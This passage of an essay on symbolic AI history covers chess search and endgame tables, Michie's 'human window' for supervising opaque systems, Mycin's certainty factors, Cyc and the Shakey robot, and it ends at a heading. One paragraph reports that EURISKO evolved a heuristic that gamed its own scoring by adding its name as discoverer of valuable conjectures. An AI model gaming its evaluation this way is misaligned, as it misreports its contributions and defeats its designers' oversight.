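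McCarthy had also bet £250 that programs would play better than an experienced amateur by 1978. He lost when the chess master David Levy beat a later version of Slate and Atkin's program in a match that year. But the programs were improving quickly. Sports Illustrated's *Let's Go, Big Beige Machine* (1977), a report from the computer championship in Toronto, said the best of them examined up to a million variations per move. They could outplay their programmers in complicated tactical fights, though they were weaker at judging positions. The former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik, who was writing a program himself, told the magazine that people tire and change slowly, whereas a computer is tireless and fast and has a great memory. Edward Lasker, a 92-year-old master, replied that some thoughts could not be programmed.

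Better evidence for deep search came in 1980. Belle, a machine with special chess hardware built at Bell Laboratories, tied for the world computer championship with Chaos, one of the few selective programs left, and won the playoff convincingly. *Computer Chess and Search* calls this perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge, though it says AI researchers were still reluctant to accept it. A playoff is a small sample, but the next champion, Cray Blitz, had also started as a selective program and relied heavily on a supercomputer's speed.

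In 1989 Garry Kasparov, the human world champion, beat Deep Thought, that year's computer champion, in both of their games. He told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that it was a good player "but without position and experience". Deep Thought's successor, IBM's Deep Blue, won the opening game of a match in 1996, which the Los Angeles Times (1996) called a startling loss for Kasparov. Kasparov won that match 4–2, but Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch 3½–2½.

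Chess programs therefore did scale with computing power, but they needed much more of it to search slightly deeper. Even with the best possible pruning, each extra half-move multiplies the work by about six, the square root of 35. Deep Thought II examined about five million positions a second and Deep Blue about 200 million, a fortyfold increase that is enough for only about two more half-moves.

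### Working backwards from the end

In endings with very few pieces, a computer can do without guessed scores altogether. The method is retrograde analysis, which starts from finished games and works backwards. Ken Thompson, who had built Belle and was one of the creators of the Unix operating system, used it in the 1970s on king and queen against king and rook. With White holding the queen, it goes like this:

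1. List every legal arrangement of the four pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark a position 0 if White has already won, by checkmate or by safely capturing the rook.
3. From each position marked 0, take back one White move in every possible way. Mark the resulting positions 1, because White can win from them in one move.
4. From each position marked 1, take back one Black move in every possible way. If all of Black's legal moves from the resulting position lead to marked positions, mark it 2, because Black cannot escape.
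5. Repeat the last two steps with higher numbers until there is nothing new to mark.

Each number is then the exact length of the win in half-moves, if both sides play perfectly. White moves to the lowest number available and Black to the highest. If a position never gets a number, White cannot force a win from it.

In *How God plays chess*, Friedel (2018) recounts Thompson's explanation of the procedure. The computation took half a day on a mainframe. Out of 1.9 million positions, over 1.7 million received a number, and the highest was 61, so the longest win takes 31 moves. Other accounts give about four million positions, probably because they count differently. *Notes on Queen and King vs. Rook and King* (McCarthy, 1980) helps explain the difference. Four pieces on 64 squares make 64⁴ arrangements, and the symmetry of the board cuts these to roughly two million. The total doubles if positions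 with White and Black to move count separately.

Endgame databases offer symbolic certainty in its strongest form because their premises are the rules of chess, which are completely known. Anyone can check an entry against the entries for positions one move away.

Endgame databases scale badly, however, because each additional piece multiplies the number of positions by about 60. Complete tables now exist for up to seven pieces, covering about 424 trillion positions, and work on eight pieces continues in 2026. *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, uses an estimate of about 10⁵⁰ positions for the whole game.

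### Masters against the table

Chess masters had considered queen against rook a routine win. At a computing conference in Toronto in 1977, Thompson invited two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to demonstrate the win against his table. Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, report that neither could win, even after many attempts, although every position they faced was winnable. Chess players learn never to separate the rook from its king in this ending, because the king protects it. The table's moves separated them repeatedly, whenever that delayed defeat the longest. Berliner and Day wanted to know the strategy behind these moves, but Thompson could tell them only that the moves were in the table.

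Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several times US champion, took up the challenge in 1978. According to Friedel, his starting position was one of only two from which a win takes the full 31 moves. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. After 45 moves Browne saw that he would not succeed in time and conceded the draw. He studied the ending, tried again from another position later that month, and captured the rook on move 50, the last one allowed. In *Browne v Belle*, DavidMMIX singles out the last 16 moves, in which Browne repeatedly forced Black to move when any move would worsen its position.

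Friedel tells a similar story about Peter Leko, a 14-year-old prodigy who stayed at his house in 1992. Leko was sure he could win the ending, but he failed. The next morning he said he had worked out the strategy in bed, in the dark, and he then played it flawlessly against the computer. So people can find a method for this ending that they can remember, though the table doesn't contain one in any form they could read.

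### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, who had led AI research at Edinburgh, thought that what happened in Toronto was a warning. He and Johnston distinguish two kinds of correct program that people cannot understand. One is a look-up table, which does almost no processing and contains no reasons. The other is a deep search, which can print all its reasons, but there may be a hundred million of them. People can follow neither, because they can hold only about seven items in short-term memory and make some 20 mental discriminations a second. Michie used the term "human window" for the narrow band of programs between these extremes, whose memory and reasoning are on a human scale.

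Van Emden and Vellino explain the human window slightly differently and more clearly. A short program that searches the whole ending is intelligible because it contains little more than the rules of chess, but nobody could carry it out by hand. Anyone could look up moves in the table, as in a telephone directory, but the moves would mean nothing to them. The human window contains the programs that people can both understand and execute.

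The warning was about systems with higher stakes than chess, such as those that control air traffic or air defence. If such a system does something that looks as wrong as separating king and rook, its supervisors have to decide at once whether it is brilliant or a malfunction. Van Emden and Vellino retell Michie's real example, from the Hoogovens steelworks in the Netherlands. In the 1970s the company put a rolling mill under computer control and kept human operators to step in if something went wrong. The operators couldn't understand the mill's behaviour. At first they were tempted to interfere when the computer was doing better than they could, and after they learned to stand back, they failed to step in when they should have.

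The second version of the objection to non-human minds, that people cannot work with them, applies to symbolic programs as much as to neural networks. Every entry in Thompson's table is explicit, exact and checkable, yet two strong players still couldn't follow it. People can check a system's answers without understanding what it is doing, but a supervisor in a hurry needs to understand it.

Michie and Johnston also state the opposing view, much like Parnas's, that the best methods for computers are bound to differ from human ones. They agree that the most efficient methods will differ, but deny that efficiency is all that matters. Their main remedy is to build programs from concepts people already use, even if the programs perform somewhat worse, because computers, unlike people, keep getting cheaper. They do not think adding a friendly interface afterwards would be enough. They consider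 rule-based expert systems a good start. They also suggest that factory robots signal to each other in synthesised speech so that supervisors can listen in, and that society might one day refuse to certify important systems whose strategies nobody can understand. For simpler jobs, such as scheduling, they accept a black box.

The loss in performance may be smaller than they feared. A chess expert can divide queen against rook into stages, each with its own goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, so that the program needs only a shallow search in each stage. Van Emden and Vellino argue that such a program would also be the cheapest, because it needs far less memory than the table and far less processing than a full search. They admit that this holds only in an idealised market, since even the cheapest real computers can now store the table. Michie thought it an open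 question for each task whether a human window exists.

### Hofstadter, McCarthy and Sutton

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that good would need general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and preferred to talk about poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996, judged the prediction thoroughly disproved. Deep Blue generated superb moves but could not answer a question like whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right at a deeper level, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game to work out the machine's weaknesses and exploit them. Kasparov's loss in the rematch weakened that defence,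 at least for chess. Hofstadter wrongly assumed that a task that takes broad intelligence in people must also take it in machines.

McCarthy's complaint that heavy computation was standing in for understanding still applied after the rematch, because it was about what researchers had learned. He wrote that they had adopted chess as the fruit fly of AI, a simple case for studying how intelligence works, but that competition and commerce then took over. He said it was as if geneticists after 1910 had bred fruit flies for racing. He expected programs to play at a human level with far less computation once researchers better understood the mechanisms of human play.

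Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" draws the opposite conclusion from the same events, favoring search and learning over built-in human knowledge. Sutton writes that most computer chess researchers had pursued methods based on human understanding of the game and were dismayed when massive search beat Kasparov. They objected that brute force was neither a general strategy nor how people played. The psychologist Peter Frey had reached a view similar to Sutton's in the 1980s. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*, he concluded that AI researchers should follow the methods of computer chess, not the other way around.

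The record up to 1997 favours Sutton on playing strength, although the winning programs all used some human knowledge. Chess 4.0 had a library of 5,000 opening positions, and grandmasters helped IBM prepare Deep Blue. McCarthy could accept all this and still complain that people had learned little about intelligence from a stronger program.

### Engines with learned evaluation

Current engines combine search with an evaluation that programmers no longer write by hand. Stockfish, one of the strongest, added a small neural network to its alpha–beta search in 2020 and later dropped its hand-written scoring. The network has to be fast because the engine runs it millions of times a second. A chess move changes only one or two pieces, so the engine can update the network's previous calculation instead of starting again. *Modern Chess AI Whitepaper* also credits automated testing, in which developers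 tune an engine by running millions of games.

Learning also gave McCarthy part of what he had asked for. AlphaZero, which learned chess by self-play, beat Stockfish in 2017 while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. Its network had learned something that made up for the smaller search, but nobody had written it down, so people who wanted to understand it had to extract it from the network.

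Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind have tried to extract chess concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to people. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that corresponded to its choice of one plan over another, and kept those that were rare in human games and that another network could learn from examples. They then gave four top grandmasters puzzles built around these concepts, let them study AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on similar new puzzles. All four did better than they had on the first set. With so few players and no control group, some of the gain may have come from practice alone. The grandmasters also learned from moves without verbal explanation, which is roughly how Browne and Leko had to learn from Thompson's table.

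## Mycin and Cyc: expert knowledge written as rules

Much of a doctor's knowledge has never had exact rules like those of chess or calculus. From the mid-1960s, researchers at Stanford University tried to get this kind of knowledge out of specialists and into programs, which they called expert systems. An expert system's knowledge base holds what the experts told its builders, which is mostly human judgement. Its inference engine applies that knowledge mechanically.

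### DENDRAL's complete lists

DENDRAL, a program begun in 1965, worked out the structure of organic molecules. A chemist gave it a molecule's formula and its mass spectrum, which records the masses of the fragments the molecule breaks into. DENDRAL used chemists' rules to turn the spectrum into constraints, such as groups of atoms that had to be present or absent. Its generator then listed every structure that satisfied the constraints and the laws of bonding. For the formula C₄H₁₀O, the laws of bonding allow four alcohols and three ethers (ignoring mirror images), so a constraint that excludes alcohols leaves three structures. DENDRAL then predicted the spectrum of each candidate and ranked the candidates by how well the predictions fitted the measured spectrum.

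If the constraints are correct, the right structure must be on the list. But the lists can get long, since a simple hydrocarbon with 20 carbon atoms has 366,319 possible structures. The chemists' constraints therefore had to rule out most of the possible structures, and a wrong constraint could rule out the right one. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter from the Mycin team's book, adds that DENDRAL's rules were all yes-or-no, and that its model of mass spectrometry largely left out chance in how molecules break up.

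### How Mycin reached a conclusion

In the 1970s another Stanford group built Mycin to advise doctors on antibiotics for meningitis and infections of the blood. The specialists who supplied its rules would not speak in yes-or-no terms. They said that one finding "suggests" another or "lends credence to" it. The team therefore attached a number between −1 and 1, called a certainty factor, to nearly every rule. Two rules of the kind Mycin used, in simplified form, are:

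- If the organism is a Gram-negative rod and the patient's immune defences are weak, this is evidence of strength 0.6 that the organism is *Pseudomonas*.
- If the organism came from the blood and is a Gram-negative rod, and the patient has serious burns, this is evidence of strength 0.4 that the organism is *Pseudomonas*.

("Gram-negative" describes bacteria that do not hold a standard laboratory stain.) Mycin applied such rules by backward chaining, which starts from the question and works back towards the facts:

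1. The goal is to identify the organism, so Mycin collects the rules whose conclusions name an organism.
2. It takes one of these rules and makes each condition a new goal. The stain is a laboratory result, so Mycin asks the doctor for it.
3. Other rules can establish whether the patient's defences are weak, for example from the drugs the patient is taking. Mycin works back through those rules and asks only for the facts they need.
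4. If the evidence for all the conditions is stronger than 0.2, Mycin applies the rule and records its support for *Pseudomonas*. Then it tries the next rule.

The doctor could ask Mycin to justify its advice, and it would display the rules it had used. This put Mycin within what Michie called the human window.

Mycin used knowledge from people but was not designed to imitate how they think. The philosopher Patrick Suppes pressed the team to say whether they were modelling how expert physicians think or how they ought to think. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, they answered neither, and said they wanted a program that made good decisions doctors could follow.

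### What the numbers mean

Both *Pseudomonas* rules apply to a burned patient with weak defences. Mycin combines two positive factors X and Y as X + Y(1 − X), which gives

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76.

The second rule closes 40% of the gap between 0.6 and 1. Taking the rules in the opposite order gives the same result.

Heckerman (2016) explains in *The Certainty-Factor Model* that a certainty factor like this one measures a change in belief, so it is not the probability of *Pseudomonas*. He also gives a way to translate certainty factors into probabilities. Let λ be how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For favourable evidence, the certainty factor is 1 − 1/λ, so a factor of 0.6 means λ = 5/2, and 0.4 means λ = 5/3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, we can multiply these values to get a combined λ of 25/6. The combined certainty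 factor is then 1 − 6/25 = 0.76, exactly as in Mycin.

But λ only measures how far the evidence should move a starting probability. This evidence should raise a doctor's estimated chance of *Pseudomonas* from 1% to about 4%, or from 50% to about 81%, while Mycin's figure is 0.76 in both cases.

The evidence is often not independent, either. Serious burns weaken the immune system, so the two rules partly count the same fact twice. Heckerman gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands had died at Chernobyl. If all three came from one source, they should count for much less than three independent reports, but the combining formula gives them the same weight.

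Chains of rules cause a subtler error. Suppose that under one rule a burglar alarm is strong evidence of a burglary, and under another an earthquake is strong evidence that the alarm went off. If the owner hears that the alarm has sounded and then learns of an earthquake from the radio, a burglary becomes less likely, because the earthquake explains the alarm. Chaining the rules has the opposite effect, because the earthquake increases belief in the alarm, which increases belief in a burglary. With uncertain rules, unlike in ordinary logic, it matters how a premise was established.

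Even how the rules were written could change the result. Suppose three findings are each evidence of strength 0.5 for the same disease, and a patient has all three. One rule beginning "if A or B or C" yields 0.5, but three separate rules yield 0.875. The numbers also combined how likely an organism was with how dangerous it was. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that the rules gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics.

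The Mycin team knew about many of these problems by 1976. They changed how the scheme handled conflicting evidence but otherwise kept it, because the program's decisions were good. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Mycin co-creator Edward Shortliffe later recommended belief networks, which record what depends on what and use ordinary probability.

### The blinded test of 1979

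*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult meningitis cases. A physician who did not know Mycin's methods selected the cases from hospital records. Mycin, five infectious disease specialists from the Stanford faculty, a fellow in the same field, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers also included the treatment each patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions judged all the prescriptions, which were in random order and a standard format. They did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

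| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (out of 10) | Cases where a treatable infection went uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mycin | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34–50 (42.5–62.5%) | 3–5 each | 0–1 each |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Patients' own doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

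Mycin finished first, though only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. The patients' own doctors also covered every treatable infection, but they tended to prescribe several broad-spectrum drugs at once, while Mycin was more selective. Ten cases is a small sample, and the judges often disagreed. In one case, four of them rated Mycin's choice of penicillin unacceptable, while the other four had prescribed it themselves.

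Yu and colleagues attribute Mycin's success partly to a computer's perfect recall. Doctors have a saying that one has to think of a disease to recognise it, and a rare disease stayed in Mycin's memory once someone had entered it. Mycin also checked the risk factors for each kind of meningitis every time. Combining human knowledge with perfect recall worked well here, but people had already examined the patients and written the summaries.

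### Bacteria but no patients

Mycin never went into routine use. McCarthy (1984) wrote in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that the program could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It did not really represent patients either. It asked many questions about the current patient but could not compare that patient with another, which would have made it hard to modify Mycin to learn from experience.

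If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, Mycin recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then, because the immediate danger is diarrhoea. Mycin did reasonably well as long as its user supplied the common sense it lacked. McCarthy called such programs brittle, meaning they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually do not detect their own limits.

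This is a serious failing in a proposed agent, and it supports the objection that a non-human mind cannot tell what matters. Every step in Mycin's reasoning towards tetracycline can be inspected, and the rules may all be sound, but the system has no representation of the reason for giving medicine.

The brittleness came partly from how the knowledge was written. In the same lecture, McCarthy gave the example that colliding objects often make a noise. A person can use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one or to explain one. A rule like Mycin's contains a fact only as part of one procedure, so a program needs another rule to use the fact for another purpose.

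Each rule also took up experts' time, and Mycin eventually had about 500 for one small area of medicine. The rule format made the experts' task harder. Heckerman cites psychological research showing that people are most comfortable judging effects from causes, such as how often a disease produces a symptom. Mycin's rules mostly ran from symptom to disease, a judgement that also depends on how common all the competing diseases are. Medicine kept changing too, and Mycin had no rules for Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after the program was finished.

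Expert systems could still pay for themselves if they covered a narrow subject and their builders kept the rules up to date. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON to configure customers' orders and reportedly saved $40 million a year. But systems like Mycin and XCON could not use each other's knowledge, because each represented the world in its own simplified way.

### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, another Stanford researcher, first hoped that a program could find its own knowledge. His AM (Automated Mathematician), completed in 1976, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics for what to investigate next. One heuristic was that a concept with very few examples might be more interesting if made slightly less restrictive. AM rediscovered the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture, and then ran out of worthwhile things to do. It made progress again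 when Lenat added new heuristics, but only briefly each time.

The hard part for AM was deciding what was worth investigating. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, points out that a machine can easily generate endless true theorems from a set of axioms, and that the difficulty is knowing which ones human mathematicians will find interesting. AM chose what to investigate using Lenat's heuristics, so even its apparently independent exploration relied on human taste.

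Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also invent and revise heuristics. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for a tournament of the space-battle game Traveller. Most entrants built about 20 large ships, while EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and carrying many small missiles. EURISKO won, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat reviewed the program's results every morning and deleted bad heuristics, and he gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory.

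EURISKO also produced heuristics that exploited its own scoring. It rated heuristics partly by the discoveries they had contributed to, and one new heuristic soon reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat could find the trick because the rules were readable, but to prevent others like it he had to put some of the code where the program could not modify it. Explicit symbols therefore did not prevent a program from meeting its stated goal without doing what its designer intended.

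EURISKO eventually stopped producing new ideas too. In WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), Lenat recalled that around 1983 he noticed nearly every branch of AI was hitting the same "brick wall", a lack of common sense.

### Cyc's language, contexts and reasoners

In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to write common sense down by hand. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of the knowledge it needed: you have to be awake to eat, and you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Books rarely state such things because every reader knows them. Lenat planned to "prime the pump" with about a million of these statements, so that Cyc would then have enough knowledge to read text and learn for itself.

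Cyc's builders wrote its knowledge in CycL, a language based on logic but more expressive than most, since it can also make statements about beliefs, wishes and other statements. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, illustrate the reasoning with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Six pieces of common sense lead to the answer:

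1. A person's daughter is one of their children.
2. People love their children.
3. Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
5. Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
6. When something makes you happy, you smile.

The program assumes that the person is not smiling and derives a contradiction from that assumption, the facts and the six statements. It therefore concludes that the person is smiling, and it can print every step as the explanation.

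The logic is sound, but the premises are true only by default, so Lenat and Marcus call the result an argument rather than a proof. They say that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If an argument rests on a hundred premises that each hold 99% of the time, and their exceptions are unrelated, they all hold at once only about 37% of the time. With a full record of the steps, a checker knows where to look for a false premise, but not which premise is false.

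Cyc handles conflicting defaults by comparing arguments. Suppose most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque, and Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Cyc finds an argument for each language and gives priority to the one for Basque because it is more specific. Cyc originally used certainty factors too, but Lenat explains that they became unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. The team replaced most of the numbers with defaults and statements that one thing is more likely than another.

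Every statement in Cyc also belongs to one or more contexts, so Cyc can name several Jedi in the context of Star Wars and still answer that none exist in the real world. Contexts also make statements shorter, because those in a context for 2023 don't each have to mention the year.

Speed was the greatest technical difficulty. A general theorem prover can in principle work on anything written in CycL, but extremely slowly. Cyc therefore stores knowledge in several forms and uses specialised reasoners, 20 in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. One handles relations such as location, where if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C. It works out in advance every place that contains Austin, so Cyc can immediately confirm that Austin is in the Milky Way. When the reasoners were too slow for a new application, the team often asked human experts how they avoided the slow reasoning and built a new reasoner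 from the answer, so some of Cyc's shortcuts came from people, as its facts did.

Cyc's general theorem prover remained as a last resort until the team noticed that more than a million consecutive queries to it had timed out. They switched it off in about 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster. Cyc's designers had already given up completeness, the guarantee of finding every conclusion that follows.

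### Forty years of entering knowledge

By 1995 Cyc had taken about a hundred person-years and contained roughly a million hand-written statements. Lenat and Marcus put the total effort by 2023 at 2,000 person-years. In a history of Cyc based on archival research, Liu (2025) estimates about 30 million assertions at a cost of $200 million, or just under $7 each.

Cyc can answer more than these numbers indicate. Recording separately that moose are not mice, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living things, would take about a hundred million statements. Cyc's builders instead connected it to the biological classification and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other. But people still had to think of such rules and check them. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after someone melted it,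 because its builders had told it that bronze remains bronze when it melts but had told it nothing about statues. This is close to the frame problem, the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged. Hiring more people did not help much. In Cycorp's experiments, larger teams generally got less done in total, because the work became less coherent and the chains of command grew longer.

Cyc never came to acquire knowledge without human help. Lenat had expected it to begin learning from text in the mid-1990s, and in 1995 he had very high hopes for the following ten years. In 2016 he declared Cyc essentially done and turned to selling it. Yet in 2023 he and Marcus wrote that people still checked every axiom by hand before it was added to Cyc.

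Cycorp, which took over the project in 1995, found customers. Liu estimates that before 2010 about half its money came from the military and intelligence agencies. One product was a database on terrorism that analysts could query. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for finding patients for clinical studies and another for detecting insider trading. The insider-trading system flagged two people because an organisational chart showed they had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit together know each other. For each customer, staff first had to interview experts and read documents, much as Mycin's builders had.

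Liu thinks that every known commercial use of Cyc relied on standard methods for expert systems and for combining or searching databases, and that nothing shows its common sense gave it an advantage over ordinary competitors. This is hard to settle because Cycorp published little and never entered Cyc in public benchmarks. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus calls Cyc awesome in scope but unwieldy in implementation, and thinks the biggest problem for academics was that it was proprietary. In the same obituary, the AI researcher Kenneth Forbus defends Cyc, crediting it with showing that symbolic common sense can scale. Cyc did grow by a factor of about 30 after 1995 and its reasoning kept working, which is an engineering achievement. But its growth depended on human labour throughout, and it never learned on its own as Lenat had promised.

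### Cyc and language models

Lenat's paper with Marcus, finished shortly before Lenat died in 2023, makes the best case for Cyc's continued relevance. Lenat and Marcus argue that developers train language models to be plausible and not necessarily correct, whereas Cyc can show its full reasoning and the source of every fact and rule. Cyc could reject a model's false statements, or generate millions of common-sense statements to train it on. It could also look for explanations of statistical patterns. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had many noisy correlations between genetic mutations and diseases. Cyc looked for a causal chain that could explain each one, and some chains led to further predictions, such as slightly raised vitamin D levels, which the researchers could check against patient records.

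Lenat and Marcus's examples of language-model errors come from early 2023, when ChatGPT could not answer whether Romeo dies in *Romeo and Juliet*. Current models are much better, and they have undermined one of Cyc's founding assumptions. Lenat argued that statistics could not settle what "they" refers to in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", and that a machine needed hand-written knowledge before it could learn from text. Language models now routinely interpret such sentences after learning from text without hand-written common-sense knowledge, which fits Sutton's argument better than Lenat's.

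There is still a case for auditing, because a language model's explanation of an answer may not match how it produced the answer. But before Cyc can check a sentence, something has to translate it into CycL, and Cyc was always weak at natural language. When Cycorp asked GPT-3, an early language model, to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the result looked nearly right, but it had the date touching the object instead of the person. Lenat and Marcus still thought that repairing such a translation might be easier for Cyc than starting from the English alone.

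Language models can also write the knowledge base. In GPTKB, a project published in 2025, researchers asked the small model GPT-4o-mini for facts about one subject, then about the subjects mentioned in its answers, and so on. This produced 105 million statements about 2.9 million people, places and other things, at a tiny fraction of Cyc's cost. The cost comparison favors the model, because these are mostly simple facts that Cyc's builders left to databases, and no one checked them all by hand. If a model writes general rules instead, an inference engine can apply them exactly and print every step, but someone still has to check whether the rules are true, and this could cost more than writing them now that models can do the writing cheaply.

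## Shakey: a robot that plans by logic

Mycin only advised doctors, but a robot acts on its own conclusions, so it is a better test of whether explicit reasoning makes a competent agent. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built one between 1966 and 1972 and nicknamed it Shakey. The Computer History Museum describes it as the first mobile robot to reason about its actions. Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors. A large computer controlled it by radio. It had no arm, so it could only drive around and push things.

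SRI did not set out to copy people. The team knew of GPS but felt that formal logic might be more effective and easier to apply to new situations, though they accepted that it would be a poorer model of human problem solving (Raphael 1972, *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute*). Their eventual planner still took its search strategy from GPS.

### Five layers

The first version of Shakey, finished in 1969, turned each plan directly into commands and never checked whether they had worked. Raphael writes that a long plan had virtually no chance of success, because the slightest inaccuracy anywhere would ruin it. SRI rewrote nearly all the software. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, divides the second version into five levels:

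1. the vehicle itself and its radio link
2. low-level actions, such as rolling forward or tilting the camera
3. intermediate-level actions, such as pushing an object or going to a place
4. STRIPS (the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), which put intermediate-level actions together into plans
5. PLANEX, which carried out the plans and monitored them

All the levels shared a model of the world, a list of logical statements about rooms, doors, objects and the robot.

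Each intermediate-level action was a table of conditions and responses. The program read down the table, carried out the response to the first condition that held, and started again from the top. To get through a doorway, for example, Shakey drove through if it was in front of an open door, lined itself up if it was only near one, and took a picture if it did not know whether the door was open. If none of these conditions held, it drove towards the door. Programmers wrote the tables, so logic decided only which actions to take and in what order.

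### A two-step plan

STRIPS needed three pieces of information about each action. The preconditions are what must be true before the robot can take it. The delete list contains the statements that the action may make false, and the add list contains those it makes true. Here are two of Nilsson's examples, in slightly simplified notation:

| | go-through(d, x, y) | push-through(b, d, x, y) |
|---|---|---|
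| Meaning | The robot goes through door d from room x to room y | The robot pushes object b through door d from room x to room y |
| Preconditions | in(robot, x), connects(d, x, y) | in(b, x), in(robot, x), connects(d, x, y) |
| Delete list | any statement of which room the robot is in | any statement of which room the robot or b is in |
| Add list | in(robot, y) | in(robot, y), in(b, y) |

Suppose the robot is in room 1, a box is in room 2, and door D connects the rooms in both directions. The goal is in(box, room 1). STRIPS works like this:

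1. It tries to prove the goal from the model and fails, because the box is in room 2.
2. It looks for an action whose add list would supply the missing statement, and finds push-through(box, D, room 2, room 1).
3. The preconditions of that action become a new goal. The box is in room 2 and the door connects the rooms, but the robot is in the wrong room.
4. It looks for an action that would add in(robot, room 2), and finds go-through(D, room 1, room 2). The preconditions of this action already hold.
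5. It applies go-through to the model by deleting in(robot, room 1) and adding in(robot, room 2).
6. The preconditions of push-through now hold, so it applies that action too. The goal is now in the model, and the plan is to go through the door and push the box back.

This is GPS's method of reducing differences, with a theorem prover to detect them. If the descriptions of the actions are correct, the plan must lead to the goal.

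Shakey's wheels could slip, so even a valid plan could leave the robot in the wrong place. Its model therefore included an estimate of how far its recorded position might be wrong. The estimate grew with every movement, and when it became too large, Shakey photographed a nearby doorway or corner and used the picture to correct its position.

Making a plan reusable could also make it invalid. STRIPS stored plans with variables in place of particular objects' names. Some of these plans pushed two objects to different places. If STRIPS later filled in the same object for both variables, then according to the plan that object would end up in two places at once. Nilsson's report calls this an embarrassment, and the team added a condition that the two objects must be different.

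### What Shakey could do

One experiment, which SRI planned in detail and later filmed, shows the layers working together. The experimenters typed a request in English to block a certain door with a certain box. STRIPS made a five-step plan that led through a second room into the room with the boxes. The experimenters then put an extra box in front of the door Shakey was heading for. A vision routine located and measured this box and recorded in the model that it was blocking the door. Since the stored plan had variables for the doors and rooms, PLANEX could search for other values that fitted. It found a route through a third room, and Shakey did the job without a new plan. The next request was to unblock the first door, and STRIPS reused four steps of the old plan as a single action.

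PLANEX could do this because it stored, for each step, which facts the step needed and which earlier step was supposed to supply them. After every action, it looked for the latest step from which the rest of the plan would still work. It could therefore repeat a step that had failed or skip steps that luck had made unnecessary.

Planning and acting this way was extremely slow. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) reports that the program took 66 seconds to plan four steps for pushing three boxes together, and 123 seconds, 105 of them spent proving theorems, to plan five steps for reaching a point in another room. Fikes and Nilsson attached little importance to these times because much of the program was not compiled. A six-step plan for turning on a light had the robot climb onto a box and off again before pushing it to the switch. The real Shakey could not climb boxes or work switches. On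 a very good day, it could make and carry out a plan over a period of hours, according to *Shakey the robot* (Moravec, 1998). In *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), Feigenbaum guesses that it never covered a kilometre in total. By contrast, three robots at Carnegie Mellon had driven 1,000 km around their buildings by November 2014.

SRI also made the surroundings very easy to see and describe. Shakey operated in about six rooms that contained only large boxes and wedges. Their surfaces were plain red, grey or white, because black paint did not reflect enough light for the range-finder. Dark strips marked where the walls met the floor, and uniform lighting nearly eliminated shadows. The staff chose floor tiles without visible markings, but at steep camera angles their texture still caused false alarms. The model for the filmed experiments started with 170 statements, which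 was large for a planner of that time. It treated the contents of every room but one as completely known.

These preparations made the robot's task much easier, as radio beacons and a clear runway do for automatic landing in McCarthy's example. Fikes and Nilsson also warned that the search would probably fail on a problem too far beyond what the robot could already do, because there would be too many possible combinations.

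### The frame problem

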